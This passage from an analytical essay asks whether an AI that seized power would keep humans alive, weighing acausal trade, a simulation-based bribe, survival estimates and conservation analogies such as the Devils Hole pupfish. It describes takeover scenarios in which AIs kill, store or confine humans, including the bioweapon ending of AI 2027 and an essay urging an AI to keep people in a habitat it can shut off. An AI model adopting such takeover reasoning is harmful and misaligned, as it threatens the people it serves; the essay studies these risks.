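However, the losses from caring about humans may not be spread so evenly, since pausing for a month at the start of a race could lose an AI a sixth of the universe. Caring slightly about humans would not justify that loss, but Greenblatt was fairly optimistic that AIs would reach an agreement before their industry boiled the oceans.

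His reply also implies that a patient AI that puts off its kindness until it has won would do nothing for anyone who dies in the meantime. If it saved records of people's brains, or planned to create new humans later, it could act on its care for humans even after everyone alive at the start had died.

### Payment from outside

An AI that doesn't care about humans might still keep them if someone who did care made it worthwhile. In the simplest version, an AI that expands through space for long enough may meet alien civilisations, some of which might want to have humans or be sorry to learn that humans had died out. If the AI expects such a meeting, it can keep humans to sell. Yudkowsky has said he sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

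How humans fared would depend on the aliens who bought them. Until the sale, the AI would need to keep only good records of their brains, since stored data takes less space than a living population and can't rebel. Afterwards the buyers might give them a pleasant life on a planet of their own, or change them to suit alien tastes. Greenblatt's reader thought the aliens would need more than general kindness. They would have to mind the absence of humans in particular, so much that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for it.

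Other people hope an AI would keep humans alive in return for favours from humans in places it can never visit. Two parties who cannot communicate can still cooperate if each can predict the other. Each does the other a favour only because it predicts that the other would do the same. Philosophers and AI researchers call this *acausal trade*, because neither side's action causes the other's.

The usual trading partners are humans in other branches of reality, an idea that comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that view, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch. Some branches may contain humans who built AIs that do what they want, and who now own galaxies. Those humans could decide to use a few planets for whatever a hostile AI values, if that AI would spare its own humans in the branches where it won. The AI can't receive a message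 about the offer, but it may be able to work out that the offer exists.

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) turns this idea into a concrete proposal. If humanity ends up with good AI and a large part of the universe, it should simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. When a hostile AI takes over a simulated world, the people running the simulation check whether it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves the humans unharmed, and binds itself to let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real. An AI that passes this test gets ten real planets to use as it likes, as long as it tortures nobody, while one that fails gets at most a computer to run on.

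If simulated takeovers greatly outnumber real ones, a hostile AI in the real world should conclude that it is probably in a simulation. By sparing the humans, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. Versions of this idea go back at least to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007. Matolcsi admits that, despite his essay's title, nobody is tricking the AI, because humans in the luckier worlds really do give up resources to save those in the unlucky ones.

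An AI that valued every planet equally could decide whether to accept using *p*, the chance that humanity succeeds. It loses one planet with probability 1 − *p* and gains ten with probability *p*, so it gains on average if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or *p* is above one in eleven. If the chance of success were 1 per cent, humans who succeeded would have to offer more than 99 planets. If it were one in a million, they would have to offer about a million, still a tiny share of the planets in the galaxies they would own.

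Of the motives for keeping humans, this one specifies most clearly how an AI should treat them. Matolcsi would give the AI ten planets for leaving people "nicely alone", minus a deduction for everyone killed in the takeover. He would still give two if only some humans survived in freedom, and up to two for uploads if his own AI advisers assured him that the copies had experiences like those of living people. He would add up to ten for improvements to Earth that the inhabitants did not really disapprove of. An AI that wanted the planets would have to predict what people like Matolcsi approve of, which he thinks is the same sort of task as predicting what its trainers would reward.

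### Soares's objections

Soares did not think that the successful humans would have enough resources to do this. A person who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of success may be unsure whether the problem is easy or hard, rather than expecting success in 20 per cent of branches. If the problem is hard, humanity may fail in almost every branch. Soares suggested that survival might be as rare as 75 coin tosses all landing the right way. The odds against that are 2⁷⁵ to one, or about 4 × 10²² to one. Since there are roughly that many stars within reach, the survivors could give up everything they owned and not save a single star for the others.

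Matolcsi and Greenblatt answered that chance influences history more than this. Small quantum events affect which children are born. If one researcher's career reduces the danger by one part in ten billion, the accident of their birth changes the odds by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would very probably be enough if they could begin fifty years before the disaster, but he doubted they would be enough if they came only in the last few years.

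Greenblatt acknowledged that humans would have to give up a lot even if their odds were much better. Suppose humans succeed in one branch for every ten billion in which they fail. Using Ord's figures, the successful humans would have to give up a sixth of everything they owned to compensate AIs for a month's delay, and twice what they owned for a year's. If scanning people's brains lost the AIs only a trillionth of their resources, saving uploads would take 1 per cent of what the successful humans owned. So the rarer success is, the more likely they are to save only uploads, the outcome Matolcsi himself values least.

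Soares also objected that survivors might prefer to spend their planets on themselves, and that other AIs might outbid them. Survivors would also have many lost civilisations to rescue, and might not be able to tell real ones from ones that merely could have existed. He and Matolcsi tried to settle part of the argument with a bet. While they were agreeing the terms, Soares withdrew the objection about identifying real civilisations. He conceded that rescuers could watch for real alien species near them that were about to build a dangerous AI, and buy those species from it. He also accepted that the share of aliens who would do so out of something like a contractual duty was not vanishingly small.

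Soares still thought that the scheme amounted to selling humans to local aliens. A buyer could simply offer the AI two stars for a species it would otherwise destroy, without needing a simulation. Many buyers would be acting on a whim rather than keeping a bargain, so he expected any future that humans got this way to be strange rather than nice. He first suggested "oblivion" when asked what people should expect after a failure.

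Other readers objected to the promise itself, arguing that nothing people say now can bind their descendants, and that someone who has lived safely for a million years may see no point in giving ten planets to a simulated enemy. Matolcsi admitted that he wanted to make the promise now because he did not trust his later self to care as much. One commenter added that a victorious AI could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self. Matolcsi replied that the rewards would take more resources than the simulations, and that humans who want to save Earth would give up more for it than an AI that sees Earth as just another planet. Commenters also warned that agents who can make each other such offers might also be able to make threats.

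Matolcsi concedes that an AI may ignore the argument. Plenty of shrewd people would never give up a real planet for a reward from people they have never seen, and an AI might think the same way. He believes the essay is a strong case against putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 80 per cent. That conclusion seems too strong to rest on a reward that nobody has promised and that the AI may not believe in. The argument is better than its name suggests as one reason among several for an AI to hesitate before doing something it can't undo.

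### Humans as a resource

An AI might also keep humans because it finds them useful, just as humans could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. However, the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies claims that humans are almost never the most efficient solution, and a superintelligence could presumably design its own pollinators. Humans might keep some value until the AI had machines to replace them, but that would protect them only temporarily.

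A powerful AI might keep humans as a source of knowledge. In an older discussion of why AIs might need people, one participant argued that many superintelligences would study their own origins in detail. Hostile aliens could be the greatest danger such an AI faced, and the history of the one species known to have built an AI would help it guess what aliens might be like. Even an AI whose only goal was to make gold atoms would have this reason to preserve humans or run simulations of them. The participant thought the research might go on for billions of years.

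Others in the discussion doubted that it would take nearly so long. A single generation of humans might supply more than enough data, and the AI would learn less from each further study. It could also learn from other AIs, from animals, or from life forms it had designed for the purpose. The defender answered that lost history can't be recovered, but that is a weak reason to keep a living population when the AI could keep careful records instead.

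An AI might keep humans to study how they behaved in the past, but people who hope to survive have little to gain from this motive. The AI would need its subjects to live as people did in the past. One critic pointed out that this suggests short lives and poor conditions, whether the subjects have bodies or exist only as simulations. The AI would also have a reason not to cure their diseases, whereas one that cared slightly about people would have some reason to cure them.

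Some people hope that an indifferent AI would leave humans alone, as humans leave most plankton alone without thinking about it. This would work only if the AI's projects didn't interfere with human survival. Greenblatt thinks some AIs might not want rapid industrial expansion at all, perhaps because they dislike change. But he adds that if several AIs share power and only some want to expand, the expansion will happen unless the others prevent it.

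### How likely survival is

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt combines these motives into one estimate. He puts the chance that an AI which has taken over has at least a small motive to keep humans alive at perhaps 85 per cent, counting both its own care for them and what others would give it in return. If such a motive has a 20 per cent chance of failing, the chance that it exists and works is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 per cent, which he rounds to 70. He also gives a lower failure rate of 15 per cent, which reflects a 30 per cent chance that the motive is large (more than a thousandth of the AI's priorities). This raises the result to about 72 per cent.

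That leaves a little over a quarter of cases in which nothing would stop industrial expansion from killing people. Some AIs might not expand quickly, so Greenblatt estimates a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

He also gives the takeover itself a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction if industry does not. He adds another 4 per cent for AIs that want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans appear everywhere in training data, so an AI could end up with strong and peculiar wishes about them, although he expects most AIs to outgrow such specific wishes. Together with the risk from industry, these figures put the chance of extinction at roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, which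 adds another 26 per cent of humanity and brings the expected death toll to about half.

The arithmetic is sound, but the 85 per cent is the least supported figure. Greenblatt lists reasons for it but says that he ran out of time to discuss them. The reader who imagined the AI that would not give away a star agreed with the structure of the argument but could not go above 10 to 15 per cent. That reader gave about 1 per cent to the AI's own preferences, 1 per cent to trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10 per cent to dealings with aliens. Using 15 per cent instead of 85 lowers the chance that a small motive exists and works from 68 per cent to 12.

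The reader gave the first of those figures because developers could make an AI really care about humans only if their alignment work had gone very well, and then there would have been no takeover. The reader is right that whether an AI cares about humans and whether it takes over are related. But the reader assumes that slight care is as hard to produce as full alignment, which Christiano denies. People, for example, give cows some weight without being aligned with them.

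| Who | Estimate, if AIs take over |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About 50% that billions die |
| Soares, 2023 | Expects that people end up dead; unsure whether he would go above 90% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | About 25% extinction; about 50% of people die on average |
| Greenblatt's reader, 2025 | At most 10–15% that the AI has even a small motive to keep humans |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival |

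These estimates do not all measure the same thing. Christiano's is about billions of people dying, which could happen without human extinction, while Soares would count as dead many people whose brains an AI had stored. All of the estimates are guesses, because there are no past cases to base them on. Ten to fifteen per cent looks too low for all the motives combined, given how little anyone knows about how AIs acquire goals. But Greenblatt's 85 per cent needs more support than he has given it.

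Greenblatt's 75 per cent chance of avoiding extinction does not mean a 75 per cent chance that things go well. He counts someone as dead if an AI changes them into an extremely different person without their informed consent, or uploads them against what they would want on reflection. He notes separately that living people could suffer outcomes as bad as death or worse, which his totals leave out.

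## How humans treat the fish and other animals they conserve

As far as anyone knows, only humans have ever deliberately kept weaker species from going extinct. Conservation is therefore the only precedent for how an AI might keep humans alive. The two cases are not closely alike, but officials and scientists have documented conservation in detail.

### Species and individuals

In *What is Conservation Biology?*, the American biologist Michael Soulé (1985) laid out the principles of a science that was then very young. He called it a crisis discipline because conservationists often have to act before they know all the facts, and he compared its relation to ecology with that of surgery to physiology. He also listed the value judgements he believed most conservationists share: that the diversity of organisms, ecological complexity and evolution are good, and that living things have value whether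 or not people can use them. On this view, it is bad for humans to drive a species extinct, but Soulé described natural extinction as neutral or even good, because better-adapted organisms take over.

Soulé considered it neither necessary nor desirable to add that the suffering and early deaths of individual animals are bad, even though populations consist of individuals. Conservation protects natural processes, he wrote, "not the welfare of individuals", and evolution could not go on without hunger, disease and predation. He thought a biologist who finds an abandoned fledgling should recognise natural selection at work and not imagine that rescuing the bird would help its species. He made an exception for a sick or injured animal from a very small population if it might still breed. He did not defend cruelty, and he accepted that people may have duties to individual animals, but he wanted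 conservation and animal welfare to remain separate in theory and in politics.

How much one animal matters to a conservationist depends on how many others there are. Soulé estimated that the risk of a population dying out through bad luck in births and deaths rises steeply once it falls below roughly 10 to 30 animals. Below about 50 to 100 breeding animals, inbreeding gradually weakens them, and a population of fewer than a few hundred loses genetic variety. He added that some newer methods were producing much larger estimates for survival over the very long run. Even so, a conservationist who applied such figures to 8 billion humans could let almost all of them die and still consider the species safe.

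Conservationists have disagreed about what they should conserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* mentions species such as the spotted owl, populations of wild salmon, regions such as the Great Barrier Reef, and genetic variety. None of these is an individual animal. Kareiva and Marvier (2012) proposed a broader "conservation science" that would also aim to improve well-being, by which they meant human well-being.

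### The land ethic

Philosophers were already arguing about this distinction when Soulé wrote. J. Baird Callicott's 1980 essay *Animal Liberation* compared two ways of extending morality beyond humans. The philosopher Peter Singer and his allies campaigned against factory farms and animal experiments because they believed pain is bad, whoever feels it. Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist, had proposed a "land ethic" that covered soils, waters and plants as well as animals. He judged actions by their effect on the integrity, stability and beauty of the whole community of life.

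Many of Singer's followers became vegetarians, but Leopold enjoyed hunting from boyhood and published his memories of it in the same book as the land ethic. He seems never to have considered the treatment of hens on factory farms a pressing moral issue, though he worried a great deal about eroding soil and disappearing plants. Callicott did not think this made him stupid or hypocritical, since someone who values the community that deer, wolves and trees form together can shoot a deer without contradicting himself.

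Callicott went further in a passage that KBJ (2009) posted on an animal ethics blog, writing that animals on farms and in laboratories suffer no more than wild animals do from predators, disease, hunger and cold. He still denounced factory farming, but because it turns living processes into mechanical ones. Another post, *J. Baird Callicott on Misanthropy* (2008), quotes his comment on the writer Edward Abbey, who had said he would sooner shoot a man than a snake. Callicott suggested that Abbey was perhaps dramatising the point that humans had become so common that a choice between one human and one member of a rare species would need little discussion.

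In 1983, the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan called this sort of view "environmental fascism" because it would let people sacrifice an individual for the good of the whole. Regan held that any animal whose life can go well or badly for it has value of its own, regardless of what it contributes to anything else. In his view, belonging to a rare species does not add to that value, so the last rhinoceros has no stronger right to protection than a common cow.

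By 1998 Callicott was calling his own essay "infamous". He described a later paper, which presented animal ethics and environmental ethics as natural allies, as a corrective to the essay's excesses. In *The Land Ethic*, he replied to other philosophers' objections by arguing that duties to the community of life add to older duties to family and fellow humans and do not cancel them. That is a reasonable answer for people, who already belong to those closer communities. But an AI that adopted the land ethic would have no prior loyalty to humans unless somebody had managed to give it one.

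### Managing a stock

Fishery managers conserve fish mainly so that people can keep catching them. Soulé distinguished fishery management from conservation biology because managers serve mostly economic ends and focus on a few valuable species. Their usual benchmark is the *maximum sustainable yield*, the largest catch that fleets can take from a stock year after year without shrinking it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires coastal states to keep their stocks at levels that can produce this yield, with allowances for economic and environmental conditions.

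A stock grows slowly when few fish remain to breed, and also when there are so many that they run short of food. In the simplest model, *B* is the total weight of the fish, *K* is the most that the habitat can support, and *r* is the growth rate of a small stock with plenty of food. Each year the stock then adds

*rB*(1 − *B*/*K*)

Suppose *K* is 100,000 tonnes and *r* is 0.4. A stock of 80,000 tonnes adds 6,400 tonnes a year, and so does a stock of 20,000. Growth is fastest at half of *K*, where the stock adds 0.4 × 50,000 × 0.5 = 10,000 tonnes. Managers who wanted the largest lasting catch would therefore let fleets reduce the stock to half its natural size and then take 10,000 tonnes every year. They would have to watch the stock closely, because if it fell to 40,000 tonnes, it would add only 9,600 a year, and a fleet that kept taking 10,000 would eventually destroy it.

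If each fish weighs 50 grams, 10,000 tonnes is 200 million fish. A fleet could kill that many every year for a century, 20 billion in all, and the managers would still count the stock as fully conserved, regardless of how the fish died.

Governments seldom count individual fish, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publishes catches in tonnes, although it counts crocodiles and marine mammals one by one. Two researchers, Alison Mood and Phil Brooke, therefore estimated the number of fish caught by dividing the tonnage of each species by the typical weight of one fish. Fishcount, the project Mood works for, gives their estimate as 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year on average from 2000 to 2019. Factories turned about half of them into fishmeal and oil. Compassion in World Farming, Brooke's employer, reports in *New study reveals shocking wild caught fish numbers* (2024) that wild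 fish made up 87 per cent of all the vertebrates people reported using for food or feed in 2019. Both organisations campaign for fish, but the estimate passed peer review. It may well be too low, since the official tonnages leave out illegal catches and fish that crews discard at sea.

Few of these animals have any legal protection from a painful death. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) cites an international guideline that people should stun farmed fish before killing them, so that the fish lose consciousness at once. Crews at sea rarely stun their catch. In the United States, the federal law on humane slaughter covers cattle, pigs and sheep but not fish, and the Animal Welfare Act excludes cold-blooded animals. Britain's Animal Welfare Act of 2006 includes fish but exempts anything that happens in the normal course of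 fishing. The European Union requires those who kill farmed fish to spare them avoidable pain, but its detailed rules on stunning cover only mammals and birds. Norway and Switzerland require fish farmers to stun their fish.

### The Devils Hole pupfish

The Devils Hole pupfish is an iridescent fish about an inch long that nobody eats. The whole wild population lives in a flooded limestone cavern in the Nevada desert. The National Park Service describes the cavern as the smallest habitat of any vertebrate species. The fish depend on one rock shelf at the cavern's entrance, 11 feet by 16, for food and spawning. The water is about 33°C and contains little oxygen.

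President Truman added the cavern to a national monument in 1952, partly because this "peculiar race of desert fish" lived nowhere else. In 1968 the Cappaerts, who owned a ranch nearby, began pumping water from the same underground source. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cappaert v. United States* (1976), the pool had until then stood about 37 centimetres below a copper marker on the wall. By 1972 it was 120 centimetres below the marker, and much of the shelf was dry. The ranch employed more than 80 people, and Nevada's state engineer had approved its permits because he thought the ranch's growth was in the public interest.

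The justices ruled unanimously against the ranchers. They held that Truman had reserved enough water to preserve the pool, and that a court did not have to weigh this right against the needs of the ranch, a business worth millions of dollars. But they held that he had reserved no more than his purpose required. Truman had protected the pool for its scientific interest, so the ranchers could lower it as long as the species could survive in it. The injunction the justices upheld set the limit at 91 centimetres below the marker, which keeps most of the shelf under water but is about 55 centimetres lower than the level before the pumping began.

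The pupfish population was still not safe. Morales's *Inside Devils Hole*, written for the US Fish and Wildlife Service, reports that biologists counted an average of 200 fish each spring and 425 each autumn from 1972 to the mid-1990s. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Population of Devils Hole pupfish surges in latest count* gives a peak of 544 in 1990. Numbers then fell, for reasons that are still unclear, to 35 in the spring of 2013. The Review-Journal article also says the fish has cost millions of dollars since it came under federal protection in 1967.

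Biologists have added food to the pool since 2007. In 2013 they also set up a reserve population in a 100,000-gallon (about 380,000-litre) tank that replicates parts of the cavern. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Divers tally Devils Hole pupfish in Death Valley* describes how they scanned the rock and carved copies out of plastic foam. Each month they collect eggs from the wild, raise the young in aquariums and add them to the tank, which has held more than 400 fish. Fences and video cameras protect the cavern.

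For a while these measures seemed to be enough. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Devils Hole pupfish population 19 year high* (2022) reported 263 fish that autumn. In December 2024 and February 2025, distant earthquakes sent waves as high as six feet through the cavern, sweeping algae and eggs off the shelf. The algae could not grow back because no direct sunlight reaches the pool in winter. NPR's *As federal scientists faced turmoil, the Devils Hole pupfish reached a crisis* (2026) reports that the managers, with about 20 fish left, debated for two weeks and then released captive-bred pupfish into the cavern for the first time. They began with 19 in March 2025. By February 2026 they had released 72, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *America’s rarest fish makes stunning comeback in Southern Nevada*.

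| When | Pupfish counted in Devils Hole |
|---|---|
| Spring 2013 | 35 |
| Autumn 2022 | 263 |
| Spring 2024 | 191 |
| Autumn 2024 | 212 |
| Late February 2025, after the earthquakes | 20 |
| Spring 2025, after the first release | 38 |
| Autumn 2025 | 69 |
| Spring 2026 | 77 |
| October 2026 | 137 |

The official count in April 2025 was 38 pupfish, which may have included some of the 19 newcomers (National Park Service, 2025). *A rare Nevada fish is on the rebound* (Solis) gives the latest count as 137. Biologists believe most of these fish hatched in the cavern, since a pupfish lives only 10 to 14 months.

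Most of what the managers did for the species was probably good for the individual fish too, because food keeps fish from starving even if it is provided to save the species. But in March 2025, helping the species meant putting individual fish at risk. The team moved captive fish to the cavern because the wild population needed them. These fish had lived in what NPR calls a relatively cushy tank, where the water was slightly cooler and richer in oxygen, and Olin Feuerbacher, who looks after them, worried that they might die when they reached the cavern.

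Feuerbacher's team also decided not to clip the fins of those first fish for DNA samples, because he thought each fish would need a week of antibiotics and more time to recover. The geneticist Christopher Martin disagreed. He told NPR that he had clipped about 6,000 fish of various species without a death, and that with hundreds of fish in the tank the managers could have risked a handful. Without the samples, scientists can't tell the introduced fish from the wild ones. Both men took the risk to the fish seriously, but they were trying to protect the population, or what scientists could learn about it, rather than the individual fish.

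About sixty pupfish lifetimes have passed since 1967, which for humans would be more than 4,000 years. An AI that kept people as these managers keep pupfish would feed them, guard them and repair their habitat after disasters. It would also move some of them somewhere worse, without asking them, whenever maintaining the population required it. This would still be far better than slaughter, and many people who expect extinction would be glad of it.

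### Killing some animals to save others

Soulé listed culling and eradication among the methods that managers of nature reserves need. Wildlife agencies in the western United States restore native trout by poisoning streams with rotenone, a plant chemical that stops fish from using oxygen. They kill the trout that people introduced earlier, then restock the water with native trout. California's wildlife agency treated Silver King Creek this way from 2013 to 2015. In 2019 it returned the Paiute cutthroat trout, one of the rarest trout in the world, to its original stretch of the creek. The poisoned fish were also trout, presumably with the same capacity to suffer, but they were non-native or hybrids.

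In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a larger programme, under which trained shooters may kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years in Washington, Oregon and California. Barred owls spread west from eastern North America during the twentieth century and have been driving the rarer spotted owl out of its forests. A barred owl does nothing worse than a spotted owl when it hunts and nests, but it may be shot because its species is more common. Applied to humans, the same reasoning would put members of large nations at risk for the sake of small and distinctive peoples.

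Some conservationists reject such methods. In 2018 Arian Wallach and colleagues set out the principles of "compassionate conservation", which start from "first, do no harm" and hold that individual animals matter whether or not their species is rare. Supporters prefer measures like the guard dogs that protect penguins from foxes on Middle Island in Australia. Matt Hayward and other critics replied in 2019 that leaving invasive predators alone is also a decision, and that the animals those predators eat suffer too. If nobody kills the rats on an island, for example, they may keep eating seabird chicks until the birds are gone.

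The critics have a good case wherever no gentler method works, since refusing to kill would only change which animals die. But their case differs from Soulé's because they count the chicks' suffering as a reason to kill the rats, and he wanted to keep such reasons out of conservation. A conservationist who weighs harm to individuals on both sides might still shoot or poison some animals, but would need to show that no other method would cause fewer or less painful deaths.

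### Money and favourites

Spending gives a rough measure of how much people care about other species. American federal and state agencies reported spending about $1.2 billion on endangered and threatened species in 2020, when the country's output was about $21 trillion. The share is

1.2 × 10⁹ / 21 × 10¹² ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁵

or 57 millionths. This single item in one country is well above the millionth that Christiano thought humanity would easily spare for weak creatures. It leaves out charities and the income that ranchers and loggers lose to conservation rules. But Christiano was writing about what creatures want, and much of this money goes to keeping up numbers.

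The money is also spread very unevenly. About half went to salmon and steelhead trout on the Pacific coast, fish that people like to catch and that several Native American tribes have treaty rights to take. Together, these fish received roughly six million times as much as the Virginia fringed mountain snail, which received $100.

The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives further examples. The gastric-brooding frog, an Australian species that raised its young in its stomach, died out with little public attention, and people might prefer to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI's wish to preserve nature, if it had one, would be as mixed up with its other wants as the human wish is. The AI might even edit humans as people might edit a cruel parasite. The spending figures support the point about mixed motives, but they don't show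 whether an AI would treat humans like the salmon or like the snail. Humans would be more conspicuous to an AI than a snail is to Congress, but being favoured also carries risks, since salmon get part of their funding because people want to eat them.

### Harm and help

A participant in the 2024 thread thought Christiano had left out the harm people do to animals. People may spend more than a millionth of their resources on helping animals, but they spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs, which goes directly against what the animals want. To show that an AI would be nice to humans, someone must show both that its goals include a small preference in their favour and that its other goals do not outweigh it.

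The figures for humans support this. American farmers sold around $165 billion worth of animals and animal products in 2020, more than a hundred times what the agencies spent on endangered species. Another participant argued that Christiano overrated human kindness in general, because it depends on whom people count as part of their group and can drop to zero for everyone else. Many people who would never hurt a dog, for example, don't think about how cod are treated.

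To apply to AI, however, the objection must also assume that an AI would have a reason to mistreat humans. People harm farm animals and fish mostly to get things they can't yet get as cheaply elsewhere. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humans would be of little use to a superintelligence, it would have as little reason to farm them as to employ them, and a small concern for people would conflict less with its other aims than a small concern for chickens does with people's. The danger remains if the AI wants something that only humans can supply, or has some odd desire about humans themselves.

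Human treatment of animals is also changing, even for fish. The World Organisation for Animal Health has published guidelines on stunning farmed fish, and Britain passed a law in 2022 that recognises all vertebrates as sentient and set up a committee to examine how government policy affects their welfare. Mood and Brooke's first estimate of the number of wild-caught fish, published in 2010, was not peer reviewed, but a scientific journal has since published the updated version. These changes happened because researchers gathered evidence that fish probably feel pain and some people who learned of it thought it mattered, not because fish became more useful to people.

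So far the change has mostly reached fish farms. Fishcount estimates that people killed 124 billion farmed fish for food in 2019, within a range of 78 to 171 billion. For each of those fish, fleets caught between nine and eighteen in the wild, and almost none of the rules on humane killing apply to wild-caught fish.

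## What would be kept: persons, a population, records or altered humans

"Keeping humans" could mean several things, and under some of them nobody now alive would survive. In the same way, fishery managers can conserve a stock for a century even though every fish in it dies and others take its place. But people who hope that an AI would keep humans usually want to be among those it keeps.

| What the AI keeps | People alive at the takeover | Humanity afterwards |
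|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive, but no children | Live out their lives | Ends in little more than a century |
| A breeding population of a few thousand | Almost all die | Continues |
| Genomes or brain scans in storage | Die, unless the AI runs the scans and an upload is the same person | Ends, unless the AI uses the records |
| Uploads that run | Survive, if an upload is the same person | Continues in digital form |
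| Descendants altered to suit the AI | May live out their lives | Continues, if the descendants are still human |
| New beings modelled on humans | Die | Ends, unless the new beings count as human |

### Everyone now alive

Suppose an AI looked after all 8 billion people until they died of old age but prevented any more births. It would kill nobody, but humans would be extinct in little more than a century.

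In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years of a takeover and because of it. This would include a takeover that let everyone live a normal lifespan before humanity died out. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?*, estimating how many people an AI would kill, explicitly excluded cases in which civilisation ends after everyone has lived a normal lifespan. The two definitions don't conflict, because Greenblatt was defining the extinction of the species and the commenter was counting people killed.

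Such an AI would care about each person's wish not to die but not about whether the species continued, which is the opposite of a wildlife agency's priorities. Many people also want children, or care about what happens after their own deaths, so an AI that gave those wishes any weight would have a reason to allow births.

Greenblatt makes an exception for humans who make an informed decision to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. The exception is reasonable in principle but would be hard to apply under a superintelligence. If an AI supplied entertainment so absorbing that people stopped having children, it would be difficult to say whether they had made an informed decision to die out.

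### A breeding population

A *minimum viable population* is the smallest isolated population that is likely to last for a long time, despite the bad luck and inbreeding that Soulé warned about. One common standard is a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Genetic variety shrinks because in each generation some gene variants happen to reach none of the children. If *N* adults breed at random, the share of the original variety left after *t* generations is about

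(1 − 1/2*N*)ᵗ

Over forty human generations, or roughly a thousand years, a population with 50 breeding adults would keep 67 per cent of its genetic variety, one with 500 would keep 96 per cent, and one with 2,000 would keep 99 per cent.

A few thousand people would be enough to keep the species going. One LessWrong writer made this point in an essay addressed to a future AI, noting that people can conserve three-toed sloths without supporting a billion of them. The writer was answering an earlier argument that an AI should preserve humanity in case it later found a use for people. The writer thought this was a reason to keep some humans, but not billions of them on their home planet, where they might build rival AIs. The writer argued that a space habitat would be better for the AI, which could shut off life support or release sedatives if the inhabitants caused trouble.

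If an AI kept 4,000 people alive, one person in two million would survive. Humanity would still not be extinct on Greenblatt's definition, which requires every human to die. He therefore estimates deaths separately from extinction, and the estimate of deaths is the better guide to a person's own chances of survival.

Some forecasts give an outcome like this a significant probability. The commenter under Soares's essay at first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Given a takeover, that implies about a 17 per cent chance that some people would survive, but less than 1 per cent of the population. The commenter later decided that mass death was less likely than these figures suggest.

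Another reader, responding to Greenblatt, expected a takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone. The reader compared it to an airliner crash, claiming that about half of all crashes with any deaths kill everyone on board and that few kill an intermediate share. The reader's forecast gave 29 per cent to a single category that combined outright extinction with the survival of a tiny remnant in "zoo-like conditions". That grouping makes sense for someone wondering about their own survival, but someone who cares mainly about the species would want separate numbers.

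### Genomes and brain scans

An AI could keep even fewer people if it also kept records. Zoos already do something similar with animals. The San Diego Zoo has stored frozen animal cells since the 1970s, and in 2020 scientists used some of them to clone a black-footed ferret called Willa, who had died more than thirty years earlier. The clone was valuable to the species because she carried genes that the living ferrets had lost, but she was a new animal and did not bring Willa back.

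A genome contains no memories, so a child grown from a person's genome would be something like that person's late-born identical twin. Genomes could be enough to preserve the species, though. If an AI had several thousand of them and could raise children without human parents, the minimum viable human population would be zero, because the AI could let humans die out and start them again whenever it chose.

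A sufficiently detailed brain scan would also preserve a person's memories and character, but the person would not think or feel anything while the scan was in storage. Greenblatt agreed with a reader of the Redwood Research notes that if the AI pauses an upload and never restarts it, the person has died. He doubted this would happen often, because running some uploads takes so few resources that an AI with any motive to run them would do so.

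Other readers thought the AI might have a motive to leave the scanned humans paused. If it hoped to sell humans to aliens, it would not yet know what the buyers wanted. Some might care about humanity and still prefer an untouched scan to a population that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. Others might only want specimens to study. An AI with stored scans could sell to any of them, and could rebuild a solar system full of people for a buyer who preferred that. Greenblatt replied that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for the humans as killing them.

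The argument about buyers gives an AI a good reason to scan people early, but a weaker reason to let them die. An AI that could scan a brain without damaging it could store the copy and leave the person alive. It would have to choose between a record and a living person only if scanning destroyed the brain, or if it was in too much of a hurry to do both.

### The "race" ending of AI 2027

AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In the one where companies and governments keep racing, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the economy. By 2030 its factories have filled much of the ocean and are spreading around human settlements. It then decides that people are in the way, infects nearly everyone with biological weapons and triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors, and robots scan the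 victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

A few years later, laboratories and data centres cover the Earth. A memory bank holds the genomes of all animals and plants, including humans, along with brain scans where appropriate. Engineered creatures that resemble humans about as closely as corgis resemble wolves sit in office-like spaces all day, looking at readouts and excitedly approving of everything.

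This AI keeps no humans, but it has the information needed to restart the species and perhaps to run some of the dead as uploads. The story ends without a revival and describes the records as the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era". The corgi-like creatures do not count as surviving humans, because they exist in place of humans, whereas corgis exist alongside wolves.

Consensus-1 makes these creatures because they satisfy some of the drives of Agent-4, an earlier AI whose interests it partly serves. A note in AI 2027 describes Agent-4's goals as a "complicated kludgy mess" that roughly amounted to doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and preserving its own power. Agent-4 treated honesty and harmlessness only as means to other ends. Presumably its taste for approval is left over from training in which humans rewarded work that impressed them, and creatures designed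 to be impressed can supply that approval more reliably than humans can.

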